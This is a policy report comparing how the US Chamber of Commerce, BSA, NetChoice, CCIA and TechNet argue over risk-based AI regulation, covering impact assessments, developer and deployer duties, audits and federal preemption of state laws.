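# How US business trade groups split on risk-based AI regulation

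## The five trade groups and the terms of the dispute

US businesses lobby on artificial intelligence largely through trade associations. This report covers five of them: the US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet. All five say that AI regulation should be risk-based, with stricter rules for uses of AI, or models, that could do more harm. Hardly any business group opposes this in principle.

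The phrase "risk-based AI regulation" leaves open whether the law should impose duties on high-risk uses at all and which government should write it, and the groups disagree about both. A high-risk use is one where AI is used in decisions that seriously affect a person, such as those about hiring, lending, housing or health care.

The groups' responses to state bills in the spring of 2026 showed the difference. In March, NetChoice (2026) testified against Connecticut's SB 5, arguing that the state's unfair trade practices and data privacy statutes already deal with AI-related risks. It asked the legislature to pass the bill's educational provisions without the mandates. In May, BSA objected to SB 26-189, the bill to replace Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), it said the bill would widen the law's scope and disrupt contracts between companies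 that build AI systems and those that use them. A day later, in the BSA letter on Colorado SB 189 (2026), it asked instead for a law that assigns duties by a company's role and holds each company responsible for the risks it controls. The Chamber, in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026), asked Colorado's governor to veto a bill on pricing and pay that companies set with "surveillance data", though it allowed that narrow guardrails can be appropriate where the law has genuine gaps.

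BSA wanted better-drafted duties, NetChoice wanted no new duties, and the Chamber was slightly open to new ones. A simple count of supporters and opponents of a state bill would list all three as opponents.

### Who the groups represent

Most AI bills distinguish developers, the companies that build AI systems, from deployers, those that use them to make or support decisions. The five trade groups have different mixes of developers and deployers among their members.

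The Chamber is the broadest of the five, a federation of companies from every sector, state and local chambers, and industry associations. It does not publish a full membership list, but such a broad federation very probably consists mostly of deployers, meaning firms that buy software to screen applicants or set prices and have never trained a model. In the veto letter, the Chamber argued on behalf of such firms, citing Colorado employers and consumer-facing businesses whose everyday pricing and compensation tools the bill might cover. The Chamber also has a technology policy arm, and a commission it set up endorsed a risk-based framework in March 2023.

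BSA represents companies that make software for other businesses. In a June 2026 filing with Europe's data protection board, BSA (2026) named 46 members, including Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP, Oracle, IBM, Workday and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Meta are not on the list. The five companies that BSA (2025) welcomed the previous November are fairly typical. They sell software for tax compliance, data backup, data security, travel companies and product design. BSA's members mostly develop AI, and their customers deploy it. For example, Workday sells personnel software, and an employer that uses it to screen applicants is the deployer.

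NetChoice represents online businesses, most of which serve consumers directly. In January 2026 its members included Amazon, Meta, Netflix, Airbnb, Lyft, PayPal, Snap and OpenAI, and in a July filing NetChoice (2026) also named Elon Musk's AI company xAI as a member. Some of these companies train their own models and run them on their own users, so they are both developers and deployers. Others, such as Lyft, are mainly deployers. NetChoice has often sued to block state internet laws on First Amendment grounds.

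CCIA, founded in 1972, says it represents a "broad cross section of communications and technology firms". Its members employ more than 1.6 million people. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists board members from Amazon, Apple, Google and the satellite company EchoStar. The largest of these firms build AI and put it into products they sell or run themselves. CCIA has its own litigation center and has sued states alongside NetChoice over social media laws.

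TechNet is a network of technology chief executives and other senior executives, with offices in Washington and nine other cities and a lobbying program that covers all 50 states. TechNet's *Our Story* describes members ranging from startups to some of the world's largest companies, with more than five million employees, in fields including AI, e-commerce, the gig economy, energy, venture capital and finance. TechNet's listed council includes executives from Google, Amazon, Intuit, Etsy and Nasdaq, and a partner in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also joined TechNet. The membership therefore includes both developers of the most advanced AI and companies that mainly buy it.

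### Companies that belong to several groups

The groups' memberships overlap considerably. OpenAI joined BSA in July 2024 (BSA, 2024) and has also joined TechNet. TechNet's *Member Announcements* include Cohere and Shopify, which are also BSA members, and StubHub, which is also a NetChoice member. The chat platform Discord, another NetChoice member, has joined TechNet too.

| Company | What it sells | Groups |
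|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models and ChatGPT | BSA, NetChoice, TechNet |
| Amazon | Online retail, cloud computing | NetChoice, CCIA, TechNet |
| Google | Search, advertising, cloud computing, AI models | CCIA, TechNet |
| Box, Cohere, Shopify, Zoom | Software and AI models for businesses | BSA, TechNet |
| Discord, Etsy, StubHub | Consumer platforms and marketplaces | NetChoice, TechNet |

The real overlap is probably larger, because the CCIA entries come only from its board and the TechNet entries come from its council and its announcements. The announcements show who joined TechNet but not who has since left.

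Business interests may explain part of the split. BSA's members sell to banks, hospitals and employers, which ask hard questions before they buy. A statute that specifies what the vendor must document and what the customer must assess could settle many of those questions for everyone, while leaving much of the work to the customer. A consumer platform often both builds and runs its system, so both sets of duties fall on the same company in every state where it has users. The Chamber's members would have to do much of the assessing and notifying themselves, which gives them a reason to want few, narrow duties.

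This explanation is inferred from what the companies sell, and overlapping memberships limit how far it can be taken. OpenAI belongs to both BSA and NetChoice, so its interests are unlikely to explain both groups' positions. An association's position is also a compromise among its members, some of whom disagree with it. NetChoice noted in its July filing that its views do not necessarily represent those of all its members. Habit could matter as much as interest. NetChoice and CCIA had spent years suing states over social media laws, often successfully, before most of the AI bills arrived, so they might well treat a state AI bill as another law to challenge.

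### One law, two tools

Suppose a state passes a risk-based AI law, and a mid-sized company there uses two AI tools. One is a spreadsheet assistant that suggests formulas and flags likely typing errors. The other is a hiring filter that scores job applications and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. The law requires little or nothing of the company for the spreadsheet assistant, because a bad formula usually wastes a few hours of work. The hiring filter can keep people from getting jobs, perhaps more often if they are over fifty, and those it rejects may never learn why. The company therefore has to study the filter's likely harms, tell applicants about it and explain its decisions.

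The line between the two is hard to draw because the risk depends on the use. If the recruiter pastes the applicants' details into the spreadsheet and asks the assistant to rank them, the harmless product is doing the filter's job, and a list of dangerous products would not cover that use. Colorado's 2026 law addresses this through its definitions. According to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq, the law covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and changes how someone makes the decision. Consequential decisions are those about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in education enrollment, employment, residential real estate, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The recruiter's ranking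 probably meets that test, but using the same assistant to add up travel expenses does not.

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law of this type. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit. It requires disclosure for some lower-risk systems, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine, and leaves most other software alone. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable, which the act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them. American bills usually call these frontier models. Nobody has experience complying with the high-risk duties, the part of the act that most resembles the American bills on high-risk uses, because they do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December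 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

### Assessments, and who owes them

The main duty in dispute in the US is the impact assessment, a documented review of a system's purpose, data, likely harms and safeguards that the company usually carries out itself. Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced, required deployers of high-risk systems to complete impact assessments and have a risk management policy, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Before using such a system for a consequential decision, deployers had to notify consumers of the system's purpose, the nature of the decision and any right to opt out of profiling. Afterwards, they had to explain the decision-making process.

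In an impact assessment of the hiring filter, the employer would write down the filter's purpose, what past hiring records went into it, whether it passes over some groups of applicants more often than others, and what the recruiter does to catch its mistakes. In a third-party audit, an outside body does the checking, which costs more and requires the company to show outsiders how its product works. An impact assessment avoids both problems but lets the company judge itself, so its value depends largely on whether a regulator reads the result.

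An employer that bought the filter may not know what went into it, and the vendor may not know how the employer uses it. This is why the groups care so much about separating developers from deployers. NetChoice gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, the example of a startup that builds a customer service assistant on top of a laboratory's model. The startup tunes the model, writes its instructions, decides what it will refuse and designs the screen. The laboratory may never learn that the product exists. NetChoice concluded that whoever offers the product to the public should be responsible for any disclosure, and that no firm should answer for a counterparty's decisions outside its knowledge and control. BSA's letter on the Colorado bill relies on nearly the same principle.

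Groups that ask for duties "by role" may still disagree about which companies are developers and which are deployers. NetChoice calls the startup in its example a deployer and the laboratory the developer. Under Colorado's 2026 law, a developer is anyone doing business in the state who makes a covered decision-making technology commercially available. A startup that built a hiring filter on a laboratory's model and sold it to employers would therefore seem to be a developer in Colorado, with the employers as deployers and the laboratory further up the supply chain.

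### Federal and state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Suppose Congress required employers to tell applicants about a hiring filter, and Colorado also required an explanation for every rejection. If the federal law were a floor, Colorado's stricter rule would survive and employers there would have to do both, whereas under a ceiling they would owe only the notice. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and Congress can enact one without putting any federal rule in their place. The industry usually argues for a ceiling or a moratorium by citing the "patchwork", its word for differing state laws that one company must obey at the same time.

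In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. NetChoice applauded the order, but in its July 2026 comments on the FTC's draft statement, it warned that the statement would not have the force of law and that a company relying on it would have no viable defense against a state attorney general. It asked the FTC to recommend that Congress include an express preemption provision in a national AI standard.

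Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have passed their own. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to preempt state AI laws.

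## The case for duties on high-risk uses: the Chamber's commission and BSA

The most detailed business case for legal duties on high-risk uses comes from BSA and a commission the Chamber set up in 2022. The two are not fully independent. The commission drew much of its thinking on risk from a witness who worked for Workday, which appears on BSA's member lists, and it recommended BSA's framework as a model.

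### The commission

The Chamber asked its Commission on AI Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation for independent, bipartisan advice to policymakers. Former Representatives John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a New Jersey Republican, chaired the commission. Of the ten other commissioners, five worked for companies (Salesforce, IBM, LinkedIn, Bank of America and the data company LiveRamp), three for think tanks, and two were engineering professors. None came from a union or a civil rights group, though the Teamsters and the American Civil Liberties Union both sent witnesses.

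Between March and July 2022 the commission held hearings in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington. It heard from "over 87" expert witnesses and asked for written comments three times. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the commission's findings in March 2023 as *Report and Recommendations*, which found that a failure to regulate AI would harm the economy and could diminish individual rights. The Chamber did not commit itself to the report's framework, however. According to a note on the cover, the report reflects only the commission's views, and the head of the Chamber's technology arm wrote in the foreword that he hoped the recommendations would "spur additional dialogue".

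The commission named five pillars for AI regulation. Efficiency means enforcing existing laws first, then filling the gaps. Neutrality means writing laws about what AI does, whatever the technology. Proportionality means taking a risk-based approach where existing law falls short. Collegiality means coordinating among federal agencies, and flexibility means leaving room for voluntary standards and companies' own methods of assessing risk. Under these pillars, nobody should write a new AI rule before finding a gap in existing law, and the Chamber has since relied heavily on that condition.

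### How the commission would regulate by risk

The commission started from existing laws against discrimination in hiring and lending, which apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. It wanted agencies to have more money and expertise to enforce them. But it saw that enforcement can fail when nobody outside the company can tell how a system reached its result, so it called for regulation that requires some disclosure. This is probably the strongest step in its argument, because it treats new duties as a way to enforce existing laws.

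Where gaps remain, the commission suggested classifying uses of AI as low-to-medium, high or unacceptable risk, depending on their effect on the person. The EU's draft AI Act listed eight broad areas, such as employment and education, and the commission thought that treating every use in an area as high-risk was too broad to manage. It recommended paying particular attention to legal rights, safety, freedom, housing, education, employment and health care, but no use would be high-risk merely because it fell in one of those areas. The stricter rules would probably cover a filter that decides who gets a job interview but not a program that schedules the interviews.

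The commission would require an impact assessment in each of these areas to determine whether a use was high-risk. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, defined high-risk systems in the statute, and the assessment came afterwards. Under the commission's plan, a company would be the first to judge whether the stricter rules applied to it. The commission partly addressed this problem by saying that disclosure requirements might be necessary so that agencies or independent bodies could evaluate the assessments. It gave the example of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

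Developers and deployers would have to ensure that a high-risk system met legal safeguards and disclosure requirements before its launch. The commission wanted people to be told when an automated system was in use, to receive an explanation of the outcome, and to be able to ask for an accommodation. For lower-risk uses it preferred "soft law", meaning voluntary standards and best practices. It opposed outright bans because it expected other countries to develop the banned uses anyway, but it made exceptions for conduct that is already illegal and for extremes like those the EU prohibits.

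The commission also declined to recommend mandatory third-party audits. Data security auditors work from established international standards, but AI auditors had no agreed standards and no professional body to train or discipline them. A company could therefore shop for an auditor with favorable methods. The commission based this position on the absence of standards, so its objection should weaken as standards develop.

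Eight footnotes in the passages on risk classes, assessments and company roles cite Evangelos Razis, who testified in Washington in July 2022. The commission relied on Razis for the risk-based approach, the contrast between impact assessments and audits, and the division of responsibility between developers and deployers. The report's appendix lists Razis as a senior manager at Workday. BSA's member list of September 2023 includes Workday, along with Salesforce and IBM, whose executives sat on the commission. Workday may not have been a BSA member fourteen months earlier, when Razis testified. Still, the recommendations on assessments look more like the view of business software companies than of the retailers, manufacturers and local employers that the Chamber also represents.

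### BSA's case for a statute

BSA had published its own framework, *Confronting Bias*, in June 2021 after a year of work with member companies. It is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing bias, from a system's design to its use. The guide cites work showing that fairness has at least 21 mathematical definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. Reducing bias against one group can also increase it against another. BSA concluded that companies need a repeatable process for managing risk, with clear internal responsibilities and impact assessments. BSA's reasoning is a good argument against a single statutory test of fairness. It also suits BSA's members, since a duty to follow a process is easier to meet than a duty to achieve a result.

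Two years later BSA asked Congress to make such a process compulsory. In *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, Espinel (2023), BSA's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that best practices "are not enough, and legislation is needed". She asked for a law requiring companies to run risk management programs, conduct annual impact assessments for high-risk uses and publicly certify that they had done both. High-risk systems would be those that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, health care, insurance or access to places open to the public.

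Espinel argued that businesses will adopt only AI they trust, and that legal duties would build this trust. She also thought the duties were practical, because three state privacy laws already required impact assessments for some uses of data and seven more soon would. BSA's members seem to have agreed, since its Craig Albright said in March 2024 that they generally favored steps such as impact assessments (Bedayn, 2024, *Over 400 AI Bills Focus on Regulating AI at State-Level in US*).

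### A hiring filter goes through an assessment

BSA's *Impact Assessments*, a two-page paper of August 2023, sets out what developers and deployers should each consider. Applied to the hiring filter, which passes the top fifth of applications to a recruiter, the duties would look roughly like this:

| Subject | Vendor (developer) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the filter is for | How the employer intends to use it |
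| Information | Overview of the training data; known limitations | Notices to applicants and other transparency measures |
| Testing | How the vendor evaluated the filter before sale | How the employer evaluates it, if applicable |
| Risks | Known, likely and specific high risks, and steps to reduce them | The same, for the employer's own use |
| After launch | No separate item | Monitoring and safeguards, if applicable |

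If the vendor trained the filter on ten years of its customers' hiring decisions, and those employers preferred younger applicants, the filter may have learned to do the same. BSA describes a British medical school whose admissions tool, built from its past decisions, reproduced their bias against women and racial minorities. Deleting applicants' ages might not solve the problem, because graduation year is a good guide to age. The vendor should record this risk, perhaps remove graduation dates, test the filter again and warn customers about any weakness that remains.

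The employer then looks at its own applicants. Say 1,000 people apply, 300 of them over fifty, and the filter passes 200 to the recruiter, including 30 over fifty. The filter has passed 10% of the older applicants and about 24% of the rest. This gap is a risk that the employer should investigate and document, though it does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant experience. The employer could have the recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications, or stop using the filter until the vendor explains the difference. The vendor could not have found this gap before the sale because it did not know who would apply. An annual assessment would give the employer a reason to check again as its applicants change.

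However, BSA's list leaves some room for a weak assessment. The employer has to summarize its evaluation only "if applicable", and neither company has to send its findings to a regulator. Under Espinel's proposal, the public would learn from a certificate that the employer had done an assessment, but a rejected 55-year-old applicant would not learn about the 10% and 24% figures.

A flaw in one vendor's filter could affect many people. In a presentation for Workday, Laufer (2024) said the company's platform processes nearly one in four US job applications, though that figure isn't limited to applications that AI scores.

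### California's Automated Decisions Safety Act

California's AB 1018 tested whether BSA would support an actual bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in early 2025 as a new version of her AB 2930. According to EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), AB 1018 would require companies to test automated decision systems, tell people before using one for an important decision, and explain the decision afterwards.

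In a statement on February 24, 2025, BSA (2025) agreed with Bauer-Kahan that impact assessments and design evaluations for high-risk uses are "critical tools" against bias. It objected to the bill's "overly broad scope" and to confusion about the roles of developers and users. The Assembly passed the bill in June. In an August 11 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, BSA (2025) opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

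In the letter, BSA asked for extensive changes. It wanted narrower definitions, with duties only for systems that someone designed or substantially modified to make consequential decisions. It objected to requiring developers to evaluate a system's expected accuracy and its effects on different groups, because both depend partly on how customers use the system. It also wanted to remove the third-party audits and let only the attorney general enforce the law. BSA recognized that states were taking the lead but preferred a single national law.

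TechNet (2025) published a coalition letter against the same bill that month. The coalition warned of a "de-facto restraint on technology under the guise of an impact assessment bill" and wanted to exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer and narrow several definitions. BSA and TechNet were therefore closer on this bill, at least on its scope, than their reputations suggest.

The history of the earlier bill suggests that BSA's support for assessments can extend to actual legislation. Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) reported in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* that Workday endorsed the bill after lawmakers removed a provision letting citizens sue. Workday had also contributed to the bill's development, and a Microsoft executive supported it. Some of BSA's members were thus willing to accept a state law with real duties, but on terms they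 had helped to write.

### Can companies grade themselves?

Workday's influence on such bills drew criticism beyond California. In early 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential model bill from the company with bills in six states and found closely matching language. The duties in those bills would apply only to tools built, marketed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". An employer whose software rejects four-fifths of applicants could say that a recruiter makes the final choice, even though the recruiter never sees the rejected applicants. Workday replied that the law should distinguish tools that are the controlling factor from tools that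 only inform a person who remains in control and accountable.

Scherer also objected that letting companies assess themselves creates conflicts of interest. Bedayn and colleagues reported that labor unions had similar worries about bills in Colorado and Connecticut, which would not have routinely required companies to submit their assessments to the government. CDT (2024) urged policymakers to reject weak auditing or assessment requirements, and suggested robust disclosure as a less ambitious alternative to comprehensive workplace legislation. ACLU (2026) found that bills similar to Workday's model decreased markedly between 2024 and 2025.

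BSA responds that outside audits would not be reliable yet. Its August 2025 letter pointed out that no professional body certifies AI auditors, so their quality could vary greatly. Audits may also expose trade secrets, personal data or the system itself. Workday called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that the California bill it supported gave public authorities a role in overseeing compliance.

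These objections to mandatory audits are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the complaint that companies would be grading themselves. As the commission had suggested, a regulator could read the assessments without hiring private auditors. Critics doubt that state attorneys general have the staff or expertise to police every workplace, and BSA's proposal for AB 1018 would have left enforcement to the attorney general alone, excluding the state's Civil Rights Department and Labor Commissioner. Companies may also write down as little as possible if they expect their assessments to become public. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2024 bill partly because this might happen in litigation.

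Some states have tried to encourage audits without requiring them. California's 2025 civil rights rules let employers facing AI-related discrimination claims use evidence of their own audits in their defense, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates*. Some lawyers called this a "backdoor mandate".

### The Chamber since 2023

The Chamber still cites its commission, but it now asks for much less. Marty Durbin testified for the Chamber before a House subcommittee on June 30, 2026. Durbin (2026), in *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, credited the commission with a "policy roadmap" and called for a risk-based national framework. He wanted policymakers to use existing laws first, and said more targeted safeguards for high-impact uses "may be appropriate" where AI causes new harms that those laws do not cover. His example was a 2025 federal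 law that made it a crime to distribute intimate deepfakes without consent. That law punishes misconduct and has little to do with assessing AI tools such as hiring filters.

Durbin argued that voluntary standards often address risks better than rigid mandates, and did not ask for required impact assessments or for safeguards before launch. The Chamber did support one relevant duty through the SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill that would let consumers opt out of certain AI-driven decisions.

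The change is clearest on Europe. In 2023 the commission listed alignment with the EU's model as a benefit of risk classes, and the Chamber's technology arm had told it that US rules should align globally. In 2026 Durbin told Congress that the United States "should not import that model". But the commission had also criticized the EU's broad categories, warned that Europe's comprehensive approach might be slowing AI progress there, and favored the lighter regulation under which the American internet industry had grown. The EU's act was also still a draft in 2023, so praising its general approach did not mean accepting its final rules.

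In October 2026 the Chamber moved closer to the commission's original plan. New York City's council was considering ten AI proposals, including Introduction 2602, which would require third-party validation before companies could market, sell or deploy AI systems. Tomkowitz (2026), writing for the Chamber, asked the council to limit such obligations to clearly defined high-risk uses and to replace mandatory approval with "a risk-based assessment and documentation framework". That sounds much like an impact assessment, but the Chamber offered it as a substitute for a stricter rule. It also asked whether the city needed the bills, given New York State's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models.

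In its report, the commission had already called for applying existing law first and relying on voluntary standards for most uses, and had opposed mandatory audits. Its request for compulsory assessments has since largely disappeared, and the Chamber itself may never have supported it. In comments to the commission in February 2022, the Chamber's technology arm said that any obligation to provide impact assessments, audits or reports should apply only to high-risk uses. The Chamber was trying to limit a duty that others might impose, and it was the commission that later recommended one.

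## The case against state AI laws: NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet

NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet all want Congress to override state AI laws. Until it does, they fight state bills one at a time. NetChoice relies mostly on the First Amendment and existing law, while CCIA objects mostly to vague wording and compliance costs. TechNet often opposes a bill but also sends its sponsor pages of proposed amendments.

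In 2026, NetChoice and CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, but he signed it. The law requires employers to tell applicants about automated hiring tools, restricts AI companions and personalized feeds for minors, and protects whistleblowers at companies that develop frontier models. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* describes it as a targeted law that regulates specific high-risk applications. A similar bill had failed in 2025 under a veto threat. According to Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026), negotiators seem to have won Lamont over this time with protections for young social media users and a regulatory sandbox. The bill passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17. Most of the law was due to take effect on October 1 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

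### NetChoice: free speech and existing law

In its veto request of May 6, NetChoice (2026) made its constitutional case mainly against the parts of SB 5 on social media and chatbots. The bill would require social media platforms to show a Surgeon General's warning across 75% of the screen for 30 seconds on a user's first visit each day. NetChoice called this compelled speech and noted that a federal appeals court had rejected a warning that took up only 20% of a soda advertisement. It also cited the 2024 Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice* for the principle that a platform's choices in arranging other people's posts are protected expression.

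These arguments don't apply to a hiring filter. NetChoice instead objected that the employment sections duplicate laws against discrimination. The Chamber's commission had already recognized the weakness in that objection, which is that such laws are hard to enforce without some disclosure. NetChoice also argued against new duties by noting that Connecticut's privacy act already requires companies to conduct data protection assessments when processing personal data creates a heightened risk of harm.

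NetChoice worried more specifically about a clause under which using an AI tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination claim. It predicted that employers would give up audited tools and return to human screening, which has its own biases. But the clause might still let employers offer audit results as evidence, so the effect could be smaller than NetChoice feared.

In its July comments to the FTC, NetChoice made its First Amendment argument against the federal government as well. The FTC's draft statement treated some undisclosed shaping of an AI model's outputs as potentially deceptive. NetChoice replied that judging a company's "ideological objectives" would mean policing its editorial choices. It asked for a safe harbor for good-faith safety measures, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack, and another for companies that follow state laws in good faith. NetChoice opposes those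 state laws, but without the second safe harbor a company could face federal action for doing what its state requires.

NetChoice also asked the FTC to treat as sufficient the technical documentation that developers already publish for business customers. BSA would go further and have developers assess their high-risk systems.

The comments also give legal reasons why FTC guidance can't replace a statute. The section of the FTC Act on deception has no express preemption clause, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. Even the Justice Department avoided arguing preemption when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's earlier AI law, and relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments. These reasons are convincing, but they don't settle what a federal law should require in place of state laws.

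### CCIA: vague wording and costly assessments

In its March comments on SB 5, CCIA (2026) said AI policy should be "risk-based and innovation-enabling" but argued that the bill's definitions were so broad that they might cover customer service chatbots and workplace software. The bill required synthetic content to be "marked and detectable" without explaining whether a visible label, hidden metadata or both would do. CCIA also argued that detailed rules become outdated. It said that writing two-factor authentication into privacy law might have blocked passkeys, a newer way to log in. But it supported "appropriate transparency disclosures" and data protections for minors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that CCIA again warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" in its May 7 veto request.

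CCIA's clearest objection to impact assessments came in January, when it opposed Washington's SB 6284 (CCIA, 2026). That bill would have required an assessment before deployment and after any "intentional and substantial modification". CCIA said this would create a "compliance moat" around large companies, because startups could not afford to write a risk report for every software update. But most weekly updates are probably not substantial modifications. Such a moat would also protect CCIA's own largest members. The concern about small firms is still fair, and legislators could address it with an exemption like the one TechNet's coalition wanted in California.

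CCIA's objection to the notice requirement was stronger. Recruiters often search databases for candidates, and CCIA read the bill as requiring a personal notice to everyone the search passed over, including people who had never applied. A sponsor could fix this by requiring notice only to applicants. CCIA also asked whether AI would be a "substantial factor" in hiring if a recruiter used it only to sort resumes and people did the rest. A law that did not cover such sorting would have the same loophole that critics saw in Workday's model bill.

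In New York the same month, CCIA (2026) objected to S 1169, which would require external audits and opt-outs for high-risk systems. It also complained that the state's RAISE Act makes developers liable for what others do with their models. CCIA argued that an engine's maker isn't to blame if a mechanic modifies the engine and it explodes. This argument is about who should bear a duty, and it is compatible with placing duties on companies that modify a model.

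### TechNet: amendments to the duties

TechNet came closest to accepting duties on high-risk uses in two letters to Maryland legislators in February 2025. It opposed both bills, but TechNet's *SB 936 (Hester)* (2025) proposed editing the impact assessment duty instead of removing it. The bill required a new assessment when a high-risk system had a significant update. TechNet wanted to give the deployer 90 days from the developer's notice of the update, and its proposed text still said that the deployer "shall complete an impact assessment".

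TechNet was much less willing to let consumers learn about these systems. It asked the sponsor to delete detailed consumer disclosures, an opt-out, and a subsection on adverse decisions and human review. It also wanted a 90-day period to correct violations, no private lawsuits, and no power for the attorney general to write regulations. Under TechNet's version, an employer would have had to study its hiring filter, but rejected applicants would have had few ways to learn the results.

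Three days later, in *HB 1331 (Qi)* (2025), TechNet asked for rules on specifically defined uses instead of a general definition of high risk. The definition it proposed was itself fairly general and excluded 19 technologies, including calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets. The spreadsheet exclusion might also cover a recruiter's use of a spreadsheet's AI assistant to rank applicants. Another exclusion, for systems intended to perform "a preparatory task" to an assessment, could let the vendor of a hiring filter claim an exemption, since a recruiter reads the applications that pass.

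TechNet offered amendments to a duty without asking for it, and told the Maryland Senate that a working group would be the best first step. Its national agenda is less flexible. TechNet's *2026 Federal Policy Principles* (2026) call for a tiered, risk-based approach with federal preemption. But TechNet considers mandatory third-party audits premature and says new anti-bias obligations in housing, health, employment and consumer finance would be "unnecessarily duplicative". These are among the main areas that state bills on high-risk uses cover. In March 2026 TechNet again asked for a federal framework focused on high-risk uses, but if new anti-bias duties in those areas are unnecessary, it is unclear how much the framework would require of an employer that uses a hiring filter.

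### Which objections could a better bill meet?

The groups make three kinds of objection. Some would apply to almost any AI-specific duty, some to a bill's wording, and some to any state that tries to regulate AI on its own.

| Objection to | NetChoice | CCIA | TechNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI-specific duty | Existing law already covers the harm; some rules restrict or compel speech | Legislators should use existing law first; assessments burden startups | New anti-bias duties would duplicate civil rights law |
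| The bill's wording | "Manipulative technique" and "reasonable measures" are too vague | "Substantial factor" is too broad; some notices are unworkable | Definitions, deadlines, disclosures and private lawsuits need changing |
| State authority | States should wait for a federal framework | Separate state rules fragment the market | Congress should preempt state laws |

Legislators could resolve most of the objections to wording by rewriting the bill. That would probably not satisfy NetChoice, which asked Lamont to keep only the sections of SB 5 on education, workforce and research. CCIA's position is less clear. It told Connecticut to focus on "clearly defined gaps" in existing law, but in its Washington letter it treated the assessment itself as a burden, especially as often as the bill required it. TechNet seems the most likely of the three to accept a narrow state law, at least when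 a bill is already advancing.

Of the three, only TechNet put forward text that included a mandatory impact assessment. Unlike BSA, none of the three asked for one in these letters.

### Is there a patchwork?

The patchwork argument combines two claims, that state laws differ and that they conflict. If one state requires notices to applicants and another also requires explanations, an employer can provide both everywhere, at some cost. The laws would conflict only if one state required what another prohibited.

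NetChoice wrote in its veto request that many state obligations "directly conflict with one another". It cited Connecticut's rules for frontier developers, Colorado's for high-risk systems, Texas's bans on certain uses of AI, and California's transparency and watermarking mandates. These laws mostly cover different subjects, and NetChoice didn't identify two that a company could not obey at once. Complying with all of them is still a lot of work, particularly for a small company without its own lawyers.

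Civil society groups, including several large unions and the Consumer Federation of America, dispute even the weaker claim. In a June letter to congressional leaders, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that an "exceedingly small number" of regulatory bills had passed and that these were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". They asked for a federal floor instead.

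The industry groups' letters partly support this reply. CCIA told Washington legislators that Colorado's 2024 law "mirrors the language" of their bill. In *HB 5224*, TechNet's Gilrein (2025) told Rhode Island legislators that a multistate working group, which had informed bills in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia, was developing model legislation. The evidence on Connecticut's SB 5 is mixed. Holland & Knight (2026) found that California already had similar whistleblower protections for frontier developers, but that no AI-specific law elsewhere resembled SB 5's disclosure rules for AI subscriptions.

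The coalition did not say how many laws it had in mind, but CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%. Texas enacted 12, and North Dakota and Utah enacted 10 each. CCIA described all of these bills as regulating AI, but it took them from a National Conference of State Legislatures list that also covers matters such as task forces and states' own use of AI. Many of the 131 may therefore impose no duties on private companies. The list was dated July 10, so it also excluded laws enacted later in the year.

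Both sides could be right about 2025, since a long list of laws could include only a small number of regulatory ones, but the trend favors CCIA. Jones (2026) announced CCIA's 2026 survey on December 1 in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reporting that nearly every state with a legislative session that year had introduced AI legislation. Illinois had passed a law requiring third-party audits of certain large frontier developers. The patchwork argument is more persuasive as a forecast that state laws will contradict each other than as a claim that they already do.

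### How much would preemption save?

CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035, made up of $561 billion in tax revenue and $39 billion in savings on federal contracts.

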